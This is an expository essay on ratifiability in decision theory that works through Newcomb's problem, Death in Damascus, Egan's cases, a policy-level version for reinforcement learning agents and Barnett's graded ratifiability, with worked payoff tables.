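# Ratifiability as a test of whether a predicted policy is stable

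## What changes when others predict what an agent will do?

Ratifiability is a condition that decision theorists apply to the choices of an agent whose behaviour others can predict. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. It is ratifiable if an agent that knows it follows the policy, and knows that others have predicted this, still has no reason to depart from it. The condition matters because a prediction can change the consequences of the predicted behaviour. Rain does not depend on who carries an umbrella, but a rival, a customer or another driver who expects an act will often prepare for it, so the agent acts in different circumstances than if nobody had expected the act.

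Self-driving cars are an everyday example. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical experiment in which a car picks at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style of driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same way every day. Careful driving presumably does better, since the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if a manufacturer puts many of these cars on the road and all of them drive carefully, other drivers learn that the cars rarely take risks. They cut in front of the cars and deny them right of way, which makes journeys much longer and removes some of the safety benefit of careful driving. The paper cites reports from 2016 and 2020 of human drivers bullying timid self-driving cars in this way.

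The imagined experiment correctly shows what would happen if the cars drove carefully on one day when nobody expected it, but not what would happen if they had a reputation for careful driving. It also does not follow that the cars should drive aggressively. Once other drivers have formed the habit of cutting in, a car that drives aggressively on a particular morning may hit one of them.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

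The standard way to evaluate an act under uncertainty is by its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose passing an exam is worth 100 to a student, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and studying raises her chance of passing from 30% to 80%. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and not studying has 0.3 × 100 = 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying affects it.

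That kind of reasoning looks much better when the act has no influence on the facts in question. Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, tests it in such a case. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable forecaster has already predicted the choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this, but not what the prediction was.

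| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. If the forecaster is right 99% of the time, an agent who learned that it had taken only the opaque box would expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent who learned that it had taken both would expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under EDT the agent therefore takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing is better news whenever the forecaster is right more than 50.05% of the time. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, gives the example of a game show whose forecasts are 51% reliable and whose smaller prize is $10,000. Leaving the smaller prize is still better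 news, with an expected $510,000 against $500,000 for taking it.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest causal expected utility. An act's causal expected utility is the average value of its effects, weighted by the agent's present credences (degrees of belief) about facts the act cannot influence. One such fact is what the opaque box contains. If *m* is the agent's credence that the million is there, taking one box has a causal expected utility of $1,000,000*m*, and taking both has $1,000,000*m* + $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, whatever *m* is.

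Philosophers disagree about which answer is right. One-boxers point out that people who take only one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists accept this but reply that the problem rewards irrationality, because a person who took only the full opaque box would have done better by taking the other box as well. Both sides agree that, in this case, an act can be good evidence of a favourable forecast without causing it.

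### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends the same action however confident the agent is about what it will do. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, described a case in which CDT's recommendation depends on that confidence. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo overnight but finds Death there. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if the book names the city he is in.

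In the original story, the two cities are equally good to survive in and equally bad to die in. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, observes that this symmetry is easy to break, for instance by adding a penalty for travel or by making Death's book more reliable about one city than the other. Another way is to make dying less bad in one city. Suppose survival is worth 10 in either city, dying in Damascus is worth 0, and dying in Aleppo is worth 5, say because the man has family there. Death goes where he has predicted the man will be.

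| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Man is in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Man is in Aleppo | 10 | 5 |

Let *p* be the man's credence that Death is in Aleppo. The causal expected utility of Damascus is 10*p*, and that of Aleppo is 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 5*p*. CDT therefore favours Damascus when *p* is above two thirds and Aleppo when it is below. But *p* depends on what the man expects to do. If he starts out thinking that he will probably stay, he also thinks that Death is probably in Damascus, and CDT favours Aleppo. As he becomes sure that he will follow this advice and leave, he also becomes sure that Death is in Aleppo, and CDT then favours Damascus.

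An agent who follows EDT doesn't have this problem. If the forecaster is always right, learning that he has gone to Aleppo is worth 5 and learning that he has stayed in Damascus is worth 0, so he goes to Aleppo. The drawback is that he goes there certain that he would have survived in Damascus.

A piece of notation makes the difference between these comparisons easier to see. Write U_X(Y) for the causal expected utility of option Y, computed with the credences the agent would have on learning that it chooses X. The subscript fixes what the agent believes, and the option in brackets is the one it is evaluating. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, gives the definition as a sum, which in slightly different letters is

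U_X(Y) = Σ_k C(k | X) · V(Y, k)

where *k* runs over the possible facts that the act cannot influence, C(k | X) is the agent's credence in *k* given that it chooses X, and V(Y, k) is the value of doing Y when *k* holds. For the man in the story, *k* is the city where Death is waiting. Take a forecaster who is always right and suppose that the man learns he is going to Aleppo. He is then certain that Death is there, so

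U_Aleppo(Aleppo) = 1 × 5 + 0 × 10 = 5, and U_Aleppo(Damascus) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

If he learns instead that he is staying, U_Damascus(Damascus) is 0 and U_Damascus(Aleppo) is 10. EDT compares U_Aleppo(Aleppo), which is 5, with U_Damascus(Damascus), which is 0, so the man's beliefs change along with his act. One can also hold his beliefs fixed and change only the act. Then, whichever city he assumes he has chosen, the other has higher utility.

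### Acts and policies

In the story, Death predicts a single act. A single act is also a policy that gives one action probability 1, but an agent may follow a policy that leaves the act open, such as tossing a coin to decide where to go. Whether the coin toss helps depends on what the forecaster can know.

Suppose Death foresees the act itself, including how the coin will land. Death is then always in the city the man chooses, so the man gets 0 half the time and 5 half the time, an average of 2.5. That is worse than going to Aleppo. Now suppose Death knows the man's probabilities but cannot foresee the toss. Death can then best match the policy by going to each city with probability one half, independently of the coin. The four cells of the table are equally likely, and the man averages (0 + 10 + 10 + 5) / 4 = 6.25. This is more than the 5 he would get from a settled policy of going to Aleppo,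 which Death would predict with certainty.

Bell and colleagues model a forecaster who knows the probabilities with which an agent acts. Their model, which they call a Newcomblike decision process, is a decision problem in which rewards and transitions between situations depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. They think this set-up is more realistic for artificial agents than the usual philosophical one, in which the forecaster predicts the act and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. A program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and anyone who has its source code may be able to work out the probabilities of its actions. If the code is too complicated for that, an observer can estimate them by running the program many times and counting how often it takes each action.

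Newcomb's problem also changes when the forecaster predicts a policy. Suppose that the agent takes only the opaque box with probability *q*, and that the forecaster puts the million in with the same probability. The agent's average winnings are then $1,000 + $999,000*q*, which rises from $1,000 if the agent always takes both boxes to $1,000,000 if it always takes only the opaque box. Yet for any fixed value of *q*, taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more than taking one. Bell and colleagues treat this as a simple version of what happens to the car. The safe manoeuvre corresponds to taking both boxes, because it benefits the car on each occasion, but the car loses more by being known for it than it gains.

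### The timing of the forecast

How the forecast comes to match the agent's behaviour also matters. The examples so far have not distinguished between several ways this can happen, which differ in what the agent can affect.

In the case of the car, a company installs the driving software, and other drivers watch the cars and form their expectations before a particular car meets a particular driver at a junction. The policy therefore causes the forecast in the ordinary sense, so anyone choosing the policy at the start can count the other drivers' reactions among its effects. Causal decision theory (CDT) allows this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a similar way to reconcile the two sides in Newcomb's problem, in which a rational person who could prepare for the problem would cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition would prompt the favourable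 prediction. CDT can endorse this preparation and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes, so the agent may have good reason to adopt a policy that it will have no reason to carry out once the boxes are in front of it.

A forecast can also match the act because both have an earlier cause. In Gallow's game show, the producers run software over a contestant's social media accounts before filming and set out the money based on its forecast. The contestant's posts and her choice presumably both come from her character, and she learns of the forecast only once filming has begun, too late to choose a policy with it in mind. Medical versions of Newcomb's problem have the same form. A condition causes both a harmless, attractive behaviour and some later harm, so the behaviour is evidence of the harm but doesn't cause it. Some defenders of EDT reply that the agent can usually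 feel the earlier cause as an inclination, or "tickle", before deciding. Once the agent has taken the tickle into account, the act gives no further evidence about that cause, and EDT agrees with CDT. Gallow accepts that this sometimes happens but denies that it always does. People may lack introspective access to their own credences and desires, may not know exactly how those lead to a choice, and may choose without reflecting.

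An agent's choice can also change when the forecaster announces the forecast before the agent acts. In Gibbard and Harper's story, Death says only that he is coming, not which city he will be in. If Death said he would be in Aleppo, the man would stay in Damascus and collect 10 instead of 5. If Death said he would be in Damascus, the man would go to Aleppo and collect 10 instead of 0. So if the man believes the announcement and acts on it, no announcement that names a city can correctly predict where he will go. In Newcomb's problem, an announced prediction of two boxes can be correct, because a person who learns of it knows that the forecaster has left the opaque box empty and will take both boxes for the $1,000.

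Even a vaguer warning can change what the agent does, so an announced forecast has to predict what the agent will do after hearing it. *Death in Damascus*, a page on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of someone who will die if he stays in Damascus but who, if Death warns him, will flee to Aleppo and survive. Death cannot have a rule of warning everyone who is about to die, whatever their policies, because some people's policies would make the warning false.

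The careful car did well while other drivers had no particular expectation of how it would behave, and Aleppo looked like the right destination only until the man expected to go there. An agent that others can predict, and that can predict itself, needs a policy that still looks best once those predictions are taken into account.

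## What does the ratifiability test ask?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. The book's theory is a form of evidential decision theory (EDT). Jeffrey came to believe, because of Newcomb's problem and similar cases, that agents who follow the theory sometimes choose badly, and he tried to correct it without adding causal notions. He suggested that an agent should anticipate what it will believe once it has decided, and make a decision that will still look best given those beliefs. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel, 1986) quotes his summary of the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

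### Deciding and acting

To follow this rule, an agent must suppose it has decided on one option and then ask how good a different option would be. This is difficult in Jeffrey's theory because an act's value is calculated from probabilities conditional on that act, which are undefined if the act has no chance of happening. If deciding to do something were the same as doing it, an agent who supposed it had decided on one act could not evaluate any other. Jeffrey therefore treated the decision as a separate event before the act, with a small chance that something would prevent the agent from carrying it out, as when a person decides to speak but then has a stroke.

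He applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. Each number below is one prisoner's years in jail, written as a negative.

| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Each prisoner expects the other to do as he does. Silence points to a sentence of about one year and confession to about four, so silence is better news and EDT favours it. Suppose a prisoner has decided to confess. He is nearly certain that the other will confess too, and he would still expect this if a stroke stopped him from speaking. Confessing is therefore worth about −4 to him and silence about −10, so he can stand by his decision. If he has decided to stay silent, he expects silence from the other, and confessing looks better by about a year. Only confession is ratifiable, which is the answer Jeffrey wanted.

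The argument works only if the accident that stops a prisoner from carrying out his decision is not evidence about what the other prisoner does. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever stops one prisoner is likely to stop the other. A prisoner who decided to confess and then failed to would expect the other to have failed too, so silence is worth about −1, against −4 for confessing. The test then favours silence, although Jeffrey was still sure that confession was right. Sobel reports that in 1981 Jeffrey had endorsed ratificationism, the view that ratifiable acts are the ones worth choosing. Jeffrey gave it up as he was finishing the second edition.

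Sobel doubts that anyone would expect both prisoners to have a stroke at once, and he offers a more natural counterexample. A woman in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. She also believes that the screen flashes a signal, too brief to notice, only when there is popcorn, and always when there is, and that she will go to the lobby only if the signal influences her. Suppose she decides to stay in her seat. If she then found herself going anyway, the signal would be the likely reason, so there would probably be popcorn and going would look better than staying. Her decision to stay therefore fails Jeffrey's test. A decision to go passes, because she would then expect popcorn, and would still expect it if a stroke stopped her on the way. But Sobel thinks she should clearly stay, because she is nearly sure that there is no popcorn.

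### The causal version of the test

In both counterexamples the trouble comes from treating a slip between decision and act as evidence. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a definition that needs no slip. Like causal decision theory (CDT), it separates the agent's acts from the facts they cannot influence. It also keeps Jeffrey's probabilities of those facts given each act. In the notation introduced earlier, an option X is ratifiable if

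U_X(X) ≥ U_X(Y) for every alternative Y.

An agent can apply the test as follows:

1. Suppose that it chooses X, and work out what it would then believe about the facts its act cannot influence, such as the forecast.
2. Keep those beliefs fixed and calculate the causal expected utility of every option, including X.
3. Count X as ratifiable if no option does better than X.
4. Start again with the next option and the beliefs that go with it.

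In Newcomb's problem with a forecaster who is right 99% of the time, the results are these:

| Assumed choice | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 | No |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 | Yes |

An agent that assumes it takes one box is 99% confident that the million is there, but still expects $1,000 more from taking both. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable option. The test compares figures only within a row, while EDT compares them across rows.

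In Death in Damascus neither city passes, since assuming either choice makes the other city look better.

More than one option can also pass. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who rewards people for doing what he predicted. A person gets 1 for doing the first act if he predicted it, 2 for doing the second if he predicted that, and nothing otherwise. If the demon is always right, both acts are ratifiable, because a person who assumes they will do one act expects to get nothing if they switch to the other. In Sobel's popcorn case, which has the same structure, going and staying both pass the causal version of the test, so it no longer excludes the sensible choice, but it does not select it either.

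The causal version of the test relies on the causal judgement Jeffrey had hoped to avoid, because an agent needs it to say which facts its acts cannot influence. Skyrms points out that an agent that has made this judgement could simply maximise causal expected utility. What the test adds to CDT therefore depends on how the agent uses the result.

### Excluding options and ranking the rest

Harper (1986) argues in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* that ratifiability is a necessary condition of rational choice, because an agent who commits to an unratifiable option gains evidence that the commitment is irrational. For example, a man who resolves to flee to Aleppo gains a reason to stay by doing so. Harper thinks that reasons for an act are not good enough to act on if they disappear as soon as the agent accepts them.

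Ratifiability is a necessary condition that more than one option can meet, so Harper adds a ranking. The agent discards the unratifiable options and takes the remaining one with the highest causal expected utility by its present credences. If no option is ratifiable, the agent gets no recommendation, which Harper accepts because he regards such cases as pathological. Andy Egan, who discussed and rejected this kind of view in 2007, called it lexical ratificationism. The name comes from alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Similarly, no amount of expected utility can make up for failing the ratifiability test.

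Harper admits that this is radical, since it can exclude the option that CDT would choose. The conflict is severe in a shell game devised by Skyrms. A very reliable forecaster has put money under three shells according to which one he expects the player to take, and the player keeps whatever is under the shell she takes.

| | Forecast: shell 1 | Forecast: shell 2 | Forecast: shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
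| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

If the player assumes that she will take shell 2, shell 3 looks better, and vice versa. Only shell 1 passes the test, and it pays ten cents. Yet by her present credences, shell 1 has the highest causal expected utility only if she is more than 99.86% confident that the forecaster expected her to take it. Harper answers that she can randomise between shells 2 and 3, and that a suitable mixture is ratifiable and far more profitable than shell 1.

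That answer does not help a player who cannot randomise, or who faces a heavy penalty for doing so. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, objects that for such players Harper's rule gives no recommendation in Death in Damascus and the wrong one in the shell game. He also objects that the rule ranks acts by the agent's present credences, which go out of date when she decides because they leave out the information that the decision itself provides. Suppose that the nice demon's subject is fairly confident, until the last moment, that she will do the act worth 1. Her present credences then favour that act, so Harper's rule selects it, although she could have chosen the other and received 2.

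His amendment changes both parts of the rule. He replaces the ratifiability filter with a test of whether an option is "opposed". Option Y opposes X if Y looks better than X, assuming the agent chooses X, and no series of further switches leads back from Y to X. Each switch must go to an option that looks at least as good as the previous one, assuming the agent chooses the previous one. His reason is that leaving an option achieves nothing if the same reasoning would eventually bring the agent back to it. The agent then takes the unopposed option with the highest self-conditional utility, which in these cases is U_X(X).

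Weirich proves that every problem with finitely many options has at least one unopposed option, so his rule always selects an option. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing opposes one-boxing because a two-boxer has no reason to switch back to one box, and the rule gives the same answer as CDT. In Death in Damascus, choosing either city gives the man a reason to switch to the other, so neither is ruled out. He goes to Aleppo because he expects 5 there and 0 in Damascus. The shell-game player takes shell 3 and gets $20.

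The popcorn case is a problem for Weirich's ranking. Going and staying are both unopposed, and if U_X(X) measures self-conditional utility, going wins, because someone who learns that she is going expects to find popcorn. Sobel thinks she should obviously stay. The nice demon case has the same structure as the popcorn case, yet Weirich's intuition about the nice demon supports his own ranking, while Sobel's intuition about the popcorn supports Harper's. This may be partly because Weirich assumes an ideal agent who thinks instantaneously, while the woman in the popcorn case is responding to a signal she cannot notice.

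Even in the cases Weirich designed his rule for, an agent may have to choose an option it knows is worse. Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, describes a forecaster who fills a black box and a white box. If she expects the player to open the black box, she puts $2 in it and $1,000,000 in the white one. If she expects him to open the white box, she puts $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. Neither option is ratifiable. The player's self-conditional utilities are about $2 for black and $1 for white, so Weirich's rule, like EDT, favours black. But a player reaching for the black box is nearly certain, and correct, that the white box holds $1,000,000. Schwarz thinks opening the black box is as irrational as one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. He thinks opening the white box would also be irrational, because a player who settled on it would know he was passing up $1,000 for $1.

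### Describing where deliberation ends

Skyrms proves that under certain conditions an agent will expect to choose a ratifiable option, even if she has never heard of ratifiability. He does not use the test mainly as a rule for choosing. Suppose she knows that she will receive some piece of information, update on it and then choose the act with the highest causal expected utility, and she also knows which act each possible piece of information would lead her to choose. She can then be sure in advance that her choice will be ratifiable. If she learns that she will choose X, she learns only that she will receive one of the pieces of information that would lead her to X. X is best given any one of those pieces, so it is also best on average across them.

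In Newcomb's problem with a perfect forecaster, an agent with this much self-knowledge must be certain from the start that she will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty. She can't regard one-boxing as possible and then reject it. In Death in Damascus no city is ratifiable, so nobody choosing only between the two cities can have this self-knowledge. Failing the test there shows that the man cannot foresee his own choice in the way the proof requires, not that either city is forbidden. Skyrms suggests that an agent who sees that no option passes should set ratifiability aside and take the option with the highest current expected utility, even though she will regret it.

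The same reasoning connects the test with game theory. If all the players in a game know that they will choose in this way, share the same probabilities and already know what everyone will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

### Egan's cases

Egan's 2007 paper contains two cases that count against lexical ratificationism in different ways. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press. Let refraining be worth 0, pressing and surviving 10, and pressing and dying −90, so that pressing has a causal expected utility of 10 − 100*p*, where *p* is Paul's credence that he is a psychopath. Suppose that *p* would be 95% if he learned that he was pressing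 and 1% if he learned that he was refraining. The test then gives

U_press(press) = −85, and U_press(refrain) = 0;

U_refrain(press) = 9, and U_refrain(refrain) = 0.

Neither option passes, so the rule recommends neither. CDT, however, recommends pressing at the outset, when Paul is nearly sure that he will refrain and therefore nearly sure that he is not a psychopath. Egan thinks that Paul clearly should not press, and many readers agree.

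Joyce (2009) discusses another of Egan's cases, the Murder Lesion, in which a would-be assassin may have a brain lesion that inclines people to shoot and makes them miss. In Joyce's version, shooting has a causal expected utility of 10 − 20*p*, where *p* is the probability that she has the lesion, and refraining has 0. Shooting is ratifiable only if *p* is at most 0.5 given that she shoots, and refraining only if *p* is at least 0.5 given that she refrains. Joyce starts with *p* at 0.75 given shooting and 0.125 given refraining, so neither option is ratifiable. Joyce (2012) makes shooting with the lesion worse, with a utility of −30, which lowers the threshold to 0.25, but with the same starting values neither option is ratifiable.

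Some philosophers deny that such cases create a new problem. Schwarz argues that CDT does not really lead Paul to press the button. As Paul inclines towards pressing, he becomes less sure that he is not a psychopath, and he ends up undecided about both whether to press and whether he is one. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever case already exists against CDT, so anyone not persuaded by Newcomb's problem to give up the theory has no further reason to do so here. If either is right, the Psychopath Button does not refute CDT. But neither reply gives lexical ratificationists any advice to offer Paul.

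Egan's Three-Option Smoking Lesion is a case where lexical ratificationism does give advice. Samantha can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Brain lesions that she cannot affect determine which of these is best for her, and they also influence which she chooses. People who smoke cigars would typically have done better with cigarettes, people who smoke cigarettes would have done better with cigars, and both would have done worse by not smoking. Non-smokers typically do best as they are. Egan describes the case without numbers, but these fit it:

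| | Lesion typical of cigar smokers | Lesion typical of cigarette smokers | Lesion typical of non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigars | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Cigarettes | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Not smoking | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If her choice reliably indicates which lesion she has, not smoking is the only ratifiable option, so lexical ratificationism requires it. Her expected utility given that she does not smoke is 1, whereas it would be 5 given either kind of smoking. Smoking also has the higher causal expected utility, unless she is already very confident that she has the non-smokers' lesion.

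This medical case has the same structure as the shell game. Schwarz gets the same result by adding a third option to his two-box game: the player can decline both boxes and receive one cent, and both boxes are empty if the forecaster expected that. Declining becomes the only ratifiable option, though a player who opened either box would be sure of at least a dollar. These examples are stronger evidence against lexical ratificationism than the Psychopath Button is. A theory that gives no answer in hard cases can still be right in the others, but here the rule selects an option that almost nobody would defend.

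Johan Gustafsson later tried to repair ratificationism with a version intended to give the right recommendations in both of Egan's cases and in the ordinary Smoking Lesion, a medical version of Newcomb's problem in which smoking is harmless. Weirich's older rule already gives the intuitive answers in the Psychopath Button, where Paul should refrain because 0 is better than −85, and in the three-option case, where Samantha may smoke.

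Any rule that gives these answers must let Paul refrain even though he will then think that pressing would almost certainly have been better, and must let Samantha smoke even though smoking fails the test and another option passes it. An agent who follows such a rule may therefore be unable to stand by its decision after making it, which Jeffrey's proposal was meant to prevent. Weirich's rule also ignores how badly each option fails. In the Psychopath Button, if Paul decides to press, pressing falls short of refraining by 85, whereas if he decides to refrain, refraining falls short of pressing by only 9.

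### From acts to policies

In all these cases the agent chooses a single act. Bell and colleagues adapt the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, to apply the test to an agent that acts repeatedly or at random. The model has finite sets of situations and actions. For each situation and action, it specifies the probabilities of the next situation and of the reward. A discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

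In a Newcomblike decision process, the next situation and the reward also depend on the agent's policy. If the agent follows policy π and takes action *a* in situation *s*, the next situation is given by T(*s*, *a*, π) rather than T(*s*, *a*), and the reward function likewise includes π. The model specifies these outcomes even for actions the agent would never take under π, so it covers cases where an agent predicted to follow π does something else on one occasion. Those who respond to the policy need not respond rationally. For example, human drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car out of habit or spite.

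Q_π(*s*, *a*) is the expected discounted reward of taking action *a* in situation *s* when everyone else has responded to the agent's policy π and π selects all the agent's later actions. A policy π is strongly ratifiable if, in every situation under consideration, each action that π gives positive probability has the highest Q_π of all the available actions. This has the same form as Skyrms's definition, since the agent compares actions while holding fixed what others have responded to, which is the policy in the subscript. It also provides the gap that Jeffrey needed between decision and act, without strokes or other accidents, because the policy serves as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act.

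Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has one situation and smaller prizes: 10 or nothing in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one. As before, the agent takes only the opaque box with probability *q*, and the forecaster independently fills it with the same probability. One-boxing then has an expected reward of 10*q*. Two-boxing has 15*q* + 5(1 − *q*), which is 5 + 10*q*. The policy as a whole earns the average of the two, weighted by how often the agent does each:

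*q* × 10*q* + (1 − *q*) × (5 + 10*q*) = 5 + 5*q*.

| Probability of one-boxing | Reward for one-boxing | Reward for two-boxing | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Taking both boxes earns exactly 5 more than taking one, whatever the value of *q*. So any policy that sometimes takes one box gives some probability to an inferior action, and the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both. That policy earns 5, the lowest average of any policy. The optimal policy, which always takes one box, earns 10 but fails the test.

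One-boxing fails the test because an agent forecast to take one box would get 15 on any occasion when it took both. An agent that regularly took both would be following a different policy, which the forecaster would have predicted, and its average reward would fall towards 5. The test holds the forecast fixed and so counts the gain of 5 from a single departure, whereas comparing average rewards lets the forecast change with the policy. The two standards can agree. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, where the cities are equally good, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which is also the optimal policy.

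## How can one unratifiable option be better than another?

A pass-or-fail test treats every option that fails it alike. Both cities fail in Death in Damascus, although Aleppo seems the more sensible destination, and both options fail in Egan's Psychopath Button, although pressing seems much worse than refraining. David James Barnett's *Graded Ratifiability* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2022) replaces the test with a measurement. For each option, the agent assumes it has chosen that option and works out how far it beats its rival or falls short of it. If both fall short, the agent takes the one that falls short by less.

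### Two options

For options X and Y, the degree of ratifiability of X against Y is

R(X, Y) = U_X(X) − U_X(Y).

Under the graded rule, the agent calculates R(X, Y) and R(Y, X) and picks the option with the higher value. Both terms in R(X, Y) use the beliefs the agent would have on learning that it chooses X. With only two options, X passes the strict test exactly when R(X, Y) is at least zero, so the graded rule needs no more information than the strict test.

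In the version of Death in Damascus where dying is less bad in Aleppo and the forecaster is always right, a man who assumes he is going to Aleppo expects 5 there and 10 in Damascus, so Aleppo has a degree of −5. If he assumes he is staying in Damascus, he expects 0 there and 10 in Aleppo, so Damascus has a degree of −10. Under the graded rule he should go to Aleppo, as he should under evidential decision theory (EDT). In Newcomb's problem, the agent should take both boxes under the graded rule but only one under EDT. Whatever the agent assumes about its choice, it expects $1,000 more from both boxes than from one, so two-boxing has a degree of +1,000 and one-boxing has a degree of −1,000.

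The philosopher Alexander Pruss arrived at the same formula without knowing of Barnett's work. In a blog post, *More decision theory stuff*, Pruss (2025) wanted a rule that would agree with causal decision theory (CDT) about Newcomb's problem and with EDT about some simpler games. In a later comment, he acknowledged that Barnett had proposed the formula first and said he was still dissatisfied with it. It seemed to him contrived to fit the cases, and he did not know how to extend it beyond two options.

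But one of Pruss's puzzles gives the formula some independent support. A player must take one of two boxes, which a reliable forecaster has filled as follows.

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B |
|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $10 | $60 |
| Take box B | $50 | $0 |

Neither box is ratifiable. A player who assumes he will take A expects $10 from A and $50 from B, so A's degree is −40. If he assumes he will take B, he expects nothing from B and $60 from A, so B's degree is −60. The graded rule therefore favours A. Pruss reaches the same answer without the formula. If A paid $10 less in each column, the two boxes would be symmetrical and the player would have no reason to prefer either. The real box A pays $10 more than that whatever the forecast, and a sure $10 ought to break a tie. The formula matches this reasoning because adding a fixed bonus to one option raises its degree, and lowers the other's,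 by the amount of the bonus.

CDT gives this answer only while the player is less than 60% confident that he will take A, because above that level he thinks the forecaster has probably put $50 in B.

Two unratifiable options can also differ because of how the predictor tends to guess, even when their payoffs are equal. Gallow, who agrees with Barnett about choices between two options, describes a case where the cities are equally good but Death tends to guess Damascus. If the man goes to Damascus, Death is there 90% of the time, but if he goes to Aleppo, Death is there only 60% of the time. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, going to Aleppo gives him an expected 4 where Damascus would have given 6, a degree of −2. Going to Damascus gives him 1 where Aleppo would have given 9, a degree of −8. Gallow then replaces Death with a fairy godmother who makes the same predictions with the same reliability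 and leaves a cake in the city where she expects him to go. Both cities now pass the strict test, but the measure can still rank them. Aleppo has a degree of +2 and Damascus +8, so under the graded rule he should go to Damascus.

### What the comparison leaves out

A little algebra shows how the graded rule is related to CDT. R(X, Y) is greater than R(Y, X) exactly when

½U_X(X) + ½U_Y(X) > ½U_Y(Y) + ½U_X(Y).

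The left side is the causal expected utility of X for an agent who thinks she is equally likely to choose X or Y, and the right side is the causal expected utility of Y for the same agent. So when there are two options, the graded rule recommends whatever CDT would recommend to this agent. In Pruss's puzzle, she expects $35 from A and $25 from B.

This explains why the rule gives steady advice where CDT does not, but it also raises the question of why an agent who has some idea of what she will do should ignore that idea. Gallow answers that CDT gives such expectations too much weight. Suppose the godchild starts out 90% confident that she will go to Aleppo. CDT then recommends Aleppo, with an expected utility of 5.5 against 4.5 for Damascus. But she could resolve to go to Damascus, which would change her beliefs about where the cake is, and CDT would then recommend Damascus. Gallow thinks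 that if she may form that intention, and may then act on it, she may do both from the start. As with "tickles", he accepts that a person's initial leanings are sometimes evidence about the forecast but denies that they always are.

In Sobel's popcorn case, a woman in a cinema will go to the lobby only if a hidden signal that there is popcorn prompts her. Suppose popcorn has a utility of 10 for her and the walk has a utility of -1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that going would make her certain there was popcorn and staying would make her certain there was none. Going then has a degree of +9 and staying has a degree of +1, so the graded rule ranks going higher. If Sobel is right that she should clearly stay, the graded rule gives the same wrong answer as EDT and Weirich's rule, which ranks options by U_X(X).

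In other cases the graded rule and Weirich's rank the options differently. In Schwarz's game with a black box and a white one, Weirich's rule ranks black, which pays $2, above white, which pays $1. But a player who opens black passes up $1,000,000, while one who opens white passes up only $1,000. The degrees are −999,998 for black and −999 for white, so the graded rule ranks white higher, even though white pays half as much.

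One-boxers often complain that if two-boxers are so clever, they ought to be richer. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, replies with a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Their forecaster is right 90% of the time, so over many rounds Erica would average $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. Chloe objects that two-boxers are playing for smaller prizes, because the forecaster puts out more money for one-boxers. She proposes comparing both options within the rounds that a single player would face. In the rounds a two-boxer faces, taking one box would average $100,000, which is $1,000 less than taking both. In the rounds a one-boxer faces, taking both would average $901,000, which is $1,000 more than taking one.

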